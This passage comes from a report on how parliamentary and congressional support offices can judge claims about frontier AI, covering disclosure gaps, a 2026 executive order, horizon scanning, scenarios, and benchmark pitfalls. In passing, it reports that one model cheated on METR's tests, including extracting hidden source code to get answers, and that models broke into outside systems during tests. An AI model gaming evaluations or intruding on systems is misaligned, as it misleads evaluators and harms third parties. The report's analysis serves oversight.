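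The table shows why that matters. In the table's accessible version, Code Llama, a model that Meta built to write computer code, has no mark in the column for turning text into code. This may be a slip, but anyone who had used the model for five minutes would have noticed it, and it evidently didn't come up in the interviews with Meta.

For the second report, from October 2024, GAO asked how companies try to develop their models responsibly. The companies described their benchmark tests, safety policies, monitoring of customers' use, and red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Several said their red teams look for risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, cyber attacks, and a model's ability to copy itself without human help. Knowing that such tests existed was useful to a member of Congress in 2024, but GAO did not report how any model had performed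 on them, and it stated that it had not evaluated whether the companies' practices work.

The companies withheld some of the missing information. They gave GAO no details of their training data beyond what they had already published, and they treated the data as proprietary. They did not share how they select data to comply with their own privacy and safety policies, so GAO said it could not evaluate those processes. They also have not disclosed how much copyrighted material their training data contains. An expert told GAO that companies had become less open about training data over time.

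The reports show that eight leading developers withheld details of their data from GAO, Congress's auditor, which had no way to make them reconsider. GAO does not say that it asked for unpublished results on dangerous capabilities and was refused. It had been asked to describe commercial practice, and the companies answered many of its questions.

GAO can learn much more from agencies. For *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), it obtained AI project inventories from 11 agencies, checked them for duplicate and missing entries, and confirmed with the agencies which projects used generative AI. It reported to Congress that the number of generative AI projects had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. This information was also self-reported, but GAO could see the individual entries and question officials about them. GAO left the Department of Defense, the twelfth agency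 in the study, out of the count because it is exempt from some of the reporting requirements. The department now has the main role in the government's assessment of frontier models.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things.

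One is a classified benchmarking process to assess how good AI models are at cyber operations. The agencies also have to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has reached that level.

The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

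The order allows for government access "up to" 30 days before release, so a company that gave the government a week would also be taking part. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes the arrangement as access 30 days before release, and CRS calls it a window of 30 days. An analyst who relied on the news coverage could easily tell a member, mistakenly, that every covered model gets a month of government testing.

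The framework may also apply to only a few models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, wrote that it was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for every new version, Federal News Network reports. CRS noted in July that the order doesn't define a covered model, and that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

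The agencies apparently met their 1 August deadline. An official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). But the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

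Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A secret benchmark is also less likely to leak into training data. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role, and the order's text confirms both points. However, GAO's right to audit agencies comes from statute, so it could try to audit the benchmarking process without authorization from the order. The harder questions are whether the intelligence exception would apply and how much of the audit GAO could publish.

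The process also has no outside check. The NSA's director helps to set the threshold and then decides which models cross it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, act as independent assessors. This is an advocacy proposal, and its author acknowledges that it would add time and cost. But an analyst would also object to a system card on the grounds that the same body designed the test and marked it.

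Members of Congress can read the order, ask officials about it in hearings and request classified briefings, which the order neither requires nor forbids. A CRS analyst with a security clearance might see more than she could put in a public report. If the government announced that a model was covered, members would know that the NSA thought it unusually capable at cyber operations, but not how capable, because the threshold is secret. They would learn nothing about its abilities in biology, which the benchmark does not measure. If a model was not on the list, it may have fallen short of the threshold, or its developer may never have submitted it.

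The executive branch may learn quite a lot. CRS expects that participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming results. GAO got general descriptions of much the same subjects.

### Grading a claim

An analyst who can't run her own tests can still say how well supported a claim is. She needs to know who measured it, under what conditions, and whether anyone else has repeated the measurement. An office could put the answers on a simple scale:

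- **Reported:** only the developer vouches for the result.
- **Checked:** an outside body has measured it, or has verified the developer's evidence.
- **Repeated:** a second outside body has found something similar, and both have published their conditions.

In April, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in the leading browsers and operating systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A zero-day vulnerability is a security flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This claim about the model helped bring about the executive order. Federal News Network says the model showed it could "far outpace humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

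The first claim is about finding flaws, while the second also covers using them to break in and includes a comparison with people. An analyst should not count the two articles as two separate sources, because neither outlet tested anything. The table grades the claims on this coverage alone.

| Claim | Who measured it | Conditions stated | Repeated by others | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model found unknown flaws in major software | Apparently Anthropic | None | None cited | Reported |
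| It found thousands of them | Apparently Anthropic | None, and no rule for what counts as one flaw | None cited | Reported |
| It far outpaces humans at finding and exploiting flaws | Not stated | No human comparison described | None cited | Too vague to grade |

A claim graded "reported" can still be quite believable, as this one is. The evidence in the first row would also be easy to strengthen, because a web browser's maker can confirm whether a flaw exists. If several makers published fixes and credited the model, outsiders would have confirmed that it finds real flaws, whatever anyone thinks of Anthropic's motives.

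The claim of "thousands" of flaws is harder to check, but checking it would not require examining every flaw. Suppose Anthropic had a list of 3,000 and let an outside laboratory pick 100 at random. If 90 were genuine, the laboratory could estimate that about 2,700 of the 3,000 were genuine, with a 95 percent margin of error of roughly 180. The laboratory would have to choose the sample itself, because a company choosing its own 100 could pick the best ones.

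Even then, members would want to know whether the model had the software's source code, how much help it got from human experts, how much the search cost, and how many of the flaws existing tools would have found. A model that finds 2,700 flaws alone in a weekend is very different from one that finds them over several months with a large team sorting good reports from bad. Comparing the model with humans would take the most work, because somebody would have to give skilled people the same software and a stated amount of time.

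The analyst would next look for Anthropic's own account and then for a test by a body such as the UK AI Security Institute. If the institute found that the model could break into a simulated company network, that would be strong evidence of skill at attacking, but it would not confirm the number of flaws. PYMNTS also reports real incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside systems during tests this summer and some of the targets never noticed. A member could reasonably take these incidents more seriously than any count of flaws, but they would not change the second row of the table either.

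## Horizon scanning and trend assessment

Besides grading claims about AI models when somebody asks about them, legislative support offices do horizon scanning, a structured search for issues likely to matter to a legislature in the coming years. A POST briefing takes months, so if an office waits for a question before starting work, members may get the answer after the debate.

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signs of new issues, from issue-centred scanning, which follows a known issue for signs that it is really emerging. Exploratory scanning might first alert an office to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Issue-centred scanning would then help the office keep up with them.

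Members have little time, so an office that asks them to spend it on a subject should be able to explain how it chose.

### POST's Horizon Scan 2024

POST leads horizon scanning for the British Parliament. Attendees at a breakfast briefing in the House of Lords discussed how POST could challenge the government's foresight work as well as complement it, according to *The Institute for Buzzword Realisation*, an account by the British innovation foundation Nesta.

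POST began its *Horizon Scan 2024* (2024) early that year by asking parliamentary staff and experts at more than 60 British universities which policy topics would matter in the next two to five years. They submitted 2,903 topics, with supporting evidence, through an online tool run by the Open University.

POST grouped the topics into 12 broad "missions". It then used AI prompts written by the Open University to cluster the topics in each mission into 10 themes, making 120 themes with an average of about 24 suggestions behind each. Parliamentary staff checked that the themes and the evidence made sense, and university researchers reviewed the resulting short articles. The first articles appeared in October 2024, and POST's *Horizon scanning* page shows that others were still coming out in April 2025, more than a year after the call to experts.

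POST says that AI let it consult more people than it normally could, which is plausible for such a small office. But clustering could hide the unusual suggestions that an exploratory scan is meant to find. If 40 people write about online fraud and one writes about software that finds security flaws by itself, a program that has to produce exactly 10 themes will probably put them all under cyber crime. That theme makes sense, so staff who check only for that could miss the suggestion about software. They would be more likely to notice it if they also read a list of the topics that fitted their themes worst.

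POST calls its method "Delphi 2.0". In an ordinary Delphi exercise, experts answer the same questions separately, see how the group answered, and can then revise their views. POST names three steps: identifying issues, clustering them and prioritising them. Its summary explains the first two but not who set the priorities or how, although that is the step where a member might suspect an office of pushing an agenda.

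The contributors also had something to gain. Oliver (2024), who sat on the scan's advisory committee, told colleagues at Bournemouth University in *Emerging issues for research impact* that the scan would help them build the "Case for Support" in funding applications. This is reasonable, since universities want to do research that Parliament can use, but it means an academic who gets her subject into the scan may find it easier to fund her work on it. POST consulted universities and parliamentary staff, so it would have heard little from people inside AI companies, who had seen models that nobody outside had.

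### What POST expected of AI

POST's *Digital technologies* page lists four scan articles about AI from 7 October 2024. One covers how the UK should regulate AI, and the others cover education, the creative industries and the workforce. An article on cyber crime followed a day later. All of these subjects were still under discussion two years later. In September 2026, for example, the Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for a bill to regulate AI. Judging by their titles, none of the articles was specifically about the capabilities of frontier models.

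The workforce article has dated more than the choice of topics. POST described AI mainly as a tool that people use to draft text, analyse data and sift job applications. It cited a 2023 survey of more than 800 companies in which AI ranked eighth among the technologies firms were most likely to adopt by 2027, behind e-commerce and cloud computing. It also warned of biased results, decisions that nobody can explain and copyright disputes. These warnings remain sensible, but the article did not discuss agents like the ones that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

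It would be unfair to make too much of this, because when POST consulted its experts, the best models could do only very short tasks without help. The experts were also looking two to five years ahead, roughly 2026 to 2029, so most of that period is still to come. A better test of the scan is whether it led POST to return to the subject. POST did publish a full briefing, *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025), 14 months after the scan article.

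The workforce article ends with questions for Parliament, some of which imply an answer. One begins, "What regulation should the government put in place", which implies that some regulation is needed. A member who opposes new rules for AI at work could fairly object. The article could raise the same subject and leave the decision open by asking, "Which harms do existing laws already cover, and what would new rules add?" Another of its questions, on how anyone could reliably assess AI's impact on different regions and groups, does this well.

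POST also takes suggestions from politicians. Select committees publish "areas of research interest", subjects on which they want evidence, and POST uses them to plan its work. Politicians have more control over TAB and STOA, where they choose the subjects themselves. This protects the staff from the charge of setting the agenda, but someone still has to tell members about issues none of them has heard of.

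### How the American offices raise a subject

At the start of each Congress, CRS must give committees lists of subjects, which it uses to raise topics they haven't asked about. The law doesn't specify the lists' form or require CRS to publish them, so outsiders can't easily check whether the most recent lists included frontier AI or whether any committee acted on them.

The timing is a problem in any case, because the lists are due only at the start of each two-year Congress. The present Congress opened on 3 January 2025, and later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had trained far more cheaply than its Western competitors' models. A list delivered on the opening day would probably have missed this, and the next lists are not due until January 2027. CRS may write to a committee in between, but the law sets no date for it.

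The wording of an entry matters as much as its timing. An office can list "How federal agencies learn about accidents at AI companies" as a subject that a committee might usefully analyse, but "The need for mandatory reporting of AI accidents" is a recommendation, even on a list of subjects.

GAO's permanent horizon-scanning team, the Center for Strategic Foresight, had identified AI and deepfakes as important issues by 2018. GAO published its first technology assessment on AI in 2019 and had added seven more by March 2025. In November 2024, it began a trend report series, *On the Horizon*, and said that later reports could cover the long-term future of AI. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) still describes horizon scanning as one of the agency's strengths.

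GAO can also begin a technology assessment on its own initiative. It did this for a 2023 study of fusion energy, which it addressed to four committees and to eight other members who had expressed interest. Requests and legal duties leave GAO little room to do this for every promising subject. But its staff talk to committees twice a year and contact the office of every new member at the start of a Congress. If GAO raises a subject in one of these conversations, a committee or member could request a study of it a month later. This is a practical way to get attention for a new issue, but it makes it harder to tell whose idea the study was.

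### Trends and forecasts

Once an office has decided to watch a subject, it has to say where the subject is heading. A trend assessment is a judgement, based on existing measurements and with its uncertainty stated, of how fast and in what direction something is changing. A forecast is a prediction of what will happen by a certain date, ideally with an estimate of how likely it is. Besides measurements, it needs an assumption about whether the causes of the trend will last.

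*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), by the British government's foresight team at GO-Science, reports that the length of software task that frontier models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. The measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An analyst can report this as a trend, along with GO-Science's warning that it covers one kind of work at partial reliability.

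If she adds that the figure will reach 190 hours (nearly five working weeks) by February 2027, she has made a forecast, which assumes four more doublings at the same pace. If the pace halves, there will be only two doublings by then, and the figure will be 48 hours (a little over one working week). She can't tell from the measurements to date which is right, because that depends on things like the supply of chips and whether current training methods keep working. She could give both numbers with their assumptions, so that members know what they have to believe to accept either.

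### Five scenarios for 2030

An office can also write scenarios, which describe several possible futures without saying which one the office expects. *AI Scenarios 2030* is a good example of how to build them, although it comes from the executive. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) worked on the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the department in charge of AI policy.

GO-Science built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It picked five factors that were very important and very uncertain, and defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations whose outcomes were inconsistent, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five that were most varied and informative, and the team wrote each of these up as a story about 2030.

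For the 2026 version, GO-Science made labour displacement a separate factor, bringing the total to six. The others are capability, access to models, security, adoption and global cooperation. Each of the five scenarios gets a score from 1 to 5 on every factor. The scenarios follow three paths for capability.

| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | Scenario | How it differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn | Firms adopt AI cautiously, and defences contain most harms |
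| Slows | The same | Open Frontier | Freely downloadable models nearly catch up, and misuse spreads |
| Continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most work, and allies agree safety standards |
| Continues | The same | Transformation Economy | AI displaces many office workers, and the profits largely go abroad |
| Takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off | Countries race, neglect safety and lose control of some systems |

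Each of the first two paths has two scenarios, which lets readers see that capability alone does not determine the outcome. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028. But Slow Burn scores 4 out of 5 on security and Open Frontier scores only 2, largely because powerful models are much easier to get in Open Frontier.

A legislative support office could use the three paths to examine a proposal without backing a forecast. For example, a law might delay each new model by 30 days for testing. If progress slows and a company's best model stays at the frontier for a year, the delay takes up about 8 percent of that time. If progress speeds up and a rival overtakes the model after three months, the delay takes up a third, so the law hurts the company much more. But the dangers that testing might reveal would probably be greater too. An analyst can explain this and leave members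 to judge which path is likely and how much delay to accept.

She would have to be careful about what she borrowed, though. GO-Science gives no probabilities, so a member can't infer the odds of AI taking off from the fact that it does so in only one of the five scenarios. The team chose the scenarios for their variety, and added Augmented Growth partly to balance risks with benefits.

The five scenarios also cover a narrow range. Even the lowest capability score means that AI in 2030 is substantially better than it is today. In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and beats human experts at cyber security. That may well be right, but plenty of people think AI will disappoint sooner, and a briefing that presented these scenarios as the full range of opinion would omit their view. The office could add a sixth scenario in which progress stalls now, and explain what would have to go wrong.

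GO-Science also left British government action out of its scenarios so that officials could test policies against each one. This is sensible, but one of GO-Science's key findings is that AI could cause serious and possibly existential harm "without government intervention". A member could easily quote that in support of a bill. The scenarios cannot show whether any particular bill would help, because they include no British government action.

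### Reporting forecasts that disagree

Members will still ask what the experts expect, and the experts disagree. In its 2024 workforce article, POST reported that 48 percent of 1,896 economists surveyed thought robots and AI would displace workers and 52 percent thought they would not. It attributed the survey to the European Parliamentary Research Service, but the footnote leads to an article by a British trade association. POST did not say when the survey took place, how many jobs would have to be lost to count as displacement, or by what year. An economist who expects AI to replace a few clerks by 2050 and one who expects mass unemployment by 2027 could both have answered yes.

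Forecasts about frontier AI have the same problem, because people use one phrase for very different events. The three examples below are invented, but they show what a briefing should record.

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI can do most tasks of a remote office worker | None | 50 percent chance by 2030 |
| B | AI is better than the best professionals at every desk job | It happens this century | 50 percent chance by 2045 |
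| C | AI can do every job, including physical work | No major war or ban | 50 percent chance by 2060 |

Experts can give different dates for "human-level AI" without disagreeing, because they may use the term for different events. Suppose experts A, B and C give dates that span 30 years, but C's event is much harder to reach than A's. A newspaper might report a 30-year disagreement even though the three could agree completely about when each event will happen. An analyst who averaged their dates would get 2045, which would not be a meaningful forecast for any of the three events.

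B's even chance by 2045 assumes that the event happens this century. If B thinks there is an 80 percent chance of that, the overall chance by 2045 is 0.8 times 0.5, or 40 percent. A briefing that omits the condition makes B sound more confident than B is.

An average can mislead even when everyone answers the same question. If five experts score an issue 1 and five score it 5, the average is 3, a score that none of them gave. In GO-Science's *Drivers of technological needs project*, experts scored technical capabilities from 1 to 5, and the team calculated the spread of the scores as well as their average. Participants in four workshops then discussed and rescored the 10 capabilities on which the experts had differed most. The team also charted the spread before and after the discussion. An office should do the same, because a narrower spread might mean that someone made a good argument,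 or that junior people gave way to senior ones.

An office can consult experts without trying to bring them to agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Delphi exercise to find the main tensions that experts see in how Europe governs AI. Identifying these tensions is often more useful to a legislature than expert agreement, because members have to vote on how to resolve them.

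An office again chooses between objectivity and neutrality when it decides how much weight to give each expert. In a Delphi study of AI and skills, the polling company Ipsos started from the principle that all contributors' ideas have equal value. That rule is neutral and easy to defend. But if one forecaster has been right about AI for five years and another has been wrong every time, an objective analyst would want to tell members so. She can report the full range of forecasts with each forecaster's record alongside, provided she checks the sceptics' records as carefully as the enthusiasts'.

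### Are scans too slow for AI?

Horizon scanning and other careful methods look far too slow for frontier AI. POST ran horizon scans in 2021 and 2024 and does not appear to have published one since. Its website still featured the 2024 scan in June 2026. Some of the advice behind that scan's last articles was over a year old when they appeared. Ipsos worked on its study from November 2023 to March 2025, and GO-Science did not publish its 2023 scenarios until April 2025.

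The questions in a horizon scan stay useful longer than the answers. When GO-Science revisited its scenarios, it found that the uncertainties it had picked in 2023 still covered the main issues, and it changed them only slightly. But it rewrote every scenario and all the supporting evidence. POST's scan has aged in a similar way, since its list of AI topics still looks sound but its workforce article does not. An office can probably choose its questions every three years, as long as it updates its evidence on them much more often.

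The updating is issue-centred scanning, and it need not take much time. If one of POST's eight researchers spent half a day a week on frontier AI, reading system cards, test results and the better critics, this would use a little over 1 percent of the research staff's time. She could bring a page of notes to the quarterly meetings of POST's board. With notes like these, the board would have had several chances in 2024 and 2025 to ask for a briefing on agents.

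The notes would have other drawbacks. AI companies announce something nearly every week, so a researcher who follows the news closely may end up following the companies' publicity. A board that hears about a breakthrough every quarter will also stop listening. The office may also have to defend its choice of each item, and it would make those choices faster and with less review than it gives an article in a full scan. A short log of what the researcher considered and left out, with reasons, would help the office defend them.

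Software could do some of the reading, but an office that used a commercial AI model to sort news about AI would let one company's product help decide what members hear about that company and its rivals. In its new strategy, GAO says staff must review any AI-generated content that informs its studies, ground it in sources they can verify, and disclose it. Those are good rules for scanning too, though following them takes up part of the time the software saves.

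Not scanning also has a drawback, because members will then hear about new developments from other people. In January 2026, the all-party group on AI held its own horizon-scanning session. According to APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), it covered agents and possible successors to today's language models, and the speakers included an executive from the software company IFS and a partner at the law firm Osborne Clarke. Both work for firms with a commercial interest in how businesses use AI, though their contributions may have been excellent.

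## Which measurements can show a jump in capability

A researcher who spends half a day a week on frontier AI has to choose a few tests to follow. To show a capability jump, a test needs a history of results on the same scale, tasks that the best models still fail, and a margin of error smaller than the jump. Few tests met all three conditions in late 2026, and some of the best known had stopped doing so within a year.

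### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, the non-profit whose figures GO-Science used, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR first has to find out how long each task takes a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cyber security to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

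p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a 30-minute task, a 50 percent chance for a two-hour task and a 20 percent chance for an eight-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish these several times faster. The model succeeds about half the time across such tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

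The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double, has changed with almost every update:

| Published | Period | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to 2025 | Original set | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | Enlarged set | 131 days (165 with the original set) |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | Enlarged set | 89 days (109 with the original set) |
| November 2026 | Up to recent models | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | About 3.6 months |

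The change across the first three rows was largely AI progress speeding up, but part of it came from the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, although neither model had changed. In March 2026 METR also corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

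The November figure needs the same care. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the doubling time of 3.6 months from a report in The Information, and also says that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That doubling time is about 110 days, slower than January's 89, but METR had changed the tasks again, so this doesn't show a slowdown. An analyst should also check what a news story uses for comparison. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the doubling time on METR's original chart was four months, but METR's own paper gave seven.

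### One model with three horizons

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

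| What METR did with the cheating attempts | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The best model in February had a time horizon of about 12 hours. Doubling every four months would have brought that to roughly 25 hours by late June. The same attempts put GPT-5.6 Sol behind this trend, well ahead of it, or more than a year ahead of it, depending on the scoring rule.

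METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. An office that reported only the largest number would have announced a jump that METR didn't believe had happened. The cheating would still deserve a sentence in a briefing, because a member may care a lot that a model looks for ways around its instructions.

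Even without cheating, the horizon of a single new model is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) discusses Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about 15 months of progress, so METR's chart might not show that a model was a year ahead of the trend.

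Some of the uncertainty comes from the figures for how long people take to do each task. In January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in these times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate.

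The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A large early rise on the chart may reflect a fairly small gain in ability.

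The critics who object most strongly instead say that the tasks are too unlike real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared horizons at 80 percent success, as inferred from benchmarks, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

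An unrealistic test can still show change if its error stays about the same from one test to the next. It can mislead if AI improves faster on test-like tasks than on everything else, and there is some evidence that it does. Companies can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can mark. For its November update, METR also set tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

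### Combined indices

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to reduce dependence on any one test. Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best explain all the scores. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. Chess ratings similarly allow comparisons between players who have never met.

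The index has risen steadily. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Epoch estimates the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. None of these figures suggests a sudden leap in 2026, although scores on some individual benchmarks rose from almost zero to nearly full marks in the same period.

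An index is smooth partly because it averages results across tests. Averaging limits the effect of a fluke on one test, but it also means that the index could barely move when a model becomes much better at one dangerous skill and at nothing else.

The bigger weakness is that a public index mostly covers models that companies have released. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October and published a review of it on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's progress on its own benchmark index was 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a public index had been rising by 14 points a year, the same acceleration would raise that to about 27 points a year.

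An earlier Anthropic document gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

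That is probably the best evidence of a jump in overall capability by late 2026, but an office can't check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying that publishing it could help other developers. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to mark, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. The analyst could report the finding as METR's, give the interval, and explain that others can't repeat the calculation from the published evidence.

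A high rank on an index is also weak evidence that a model can do a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on Epoch's index, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI has suggested another overall measure, the perplexity of its base models, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. A base model is one the company has not yet trained to be a helpful assistant. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity can keep falling after a model has passed every exam. But outsiders can't measure it without access to the model, and few members would know how to interpret a drop from 8 to 7.

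### Hard benchmarks

When models do well on one benchmark, researchers write a harder one. Scores on the new test have plenty of room to rise, but the first big rise is hard to interpret because there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was about half a percent. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

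The scores differed because of the harness, which is the software that connects a model to the test and manages what stays in its context during the game. For the lower score, ARC Prize used a standard harness that does not favour any company's model. For the higher one, it used features that OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. The standard harness is the right one for comparing Astra with earlier models, because otherwise an improvement in the software could be mistaken for an improvement in the model. But customers can use OpenAI's features too, so a member who asks what the product can do might reasonably want the higher score. A briefing that gives only one score should say which harness produced it.

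Even on the standard harness, scores rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months. This may be a jump in capability, but it could also reflect gradual progress that went unmeasured, because a test that nearly every model fails cannot show progress below its pass mark. If a game takes ten correct moves and models get better at the first nine year after year, their scores stay near zero until they manage the tenth.

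FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had to be corrected after its launch in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 percent. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected Tier 4, with 43 problems instead of 50, in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the corrected version in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

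Errors in a test's answer key limit how high scores can go. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician gets about 90 percent, and her score rises when the key is corrected. Corrections could easily explain a rise of ten points, but not most of a rise from 5 percent to nearly 98. The analyst should look for old and new models' scores on the same version of the test. To measure progress after September, she needs another test, because a model twice as good as Astra would get the same score on this one.

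In February 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that companies had long used to advertise their coding models. OpenAI looked at 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The Decoder described the results in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

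That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If the tests rejected every honest solution to those problems, a perfect programmer would score 84 percent. A model that had memorised the official solutions could score higher, so gains above 84 percent might come from memorisation. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which benchmarks people use, but Epoch also rated this one "Flawed" in September.

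Comparisons between companies can be uneven even when a benchmark is sound. In November OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Those nine tasks make up 7 percent of the test, which is enough to noticeably change a 5.5-point lead.

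### Security tests

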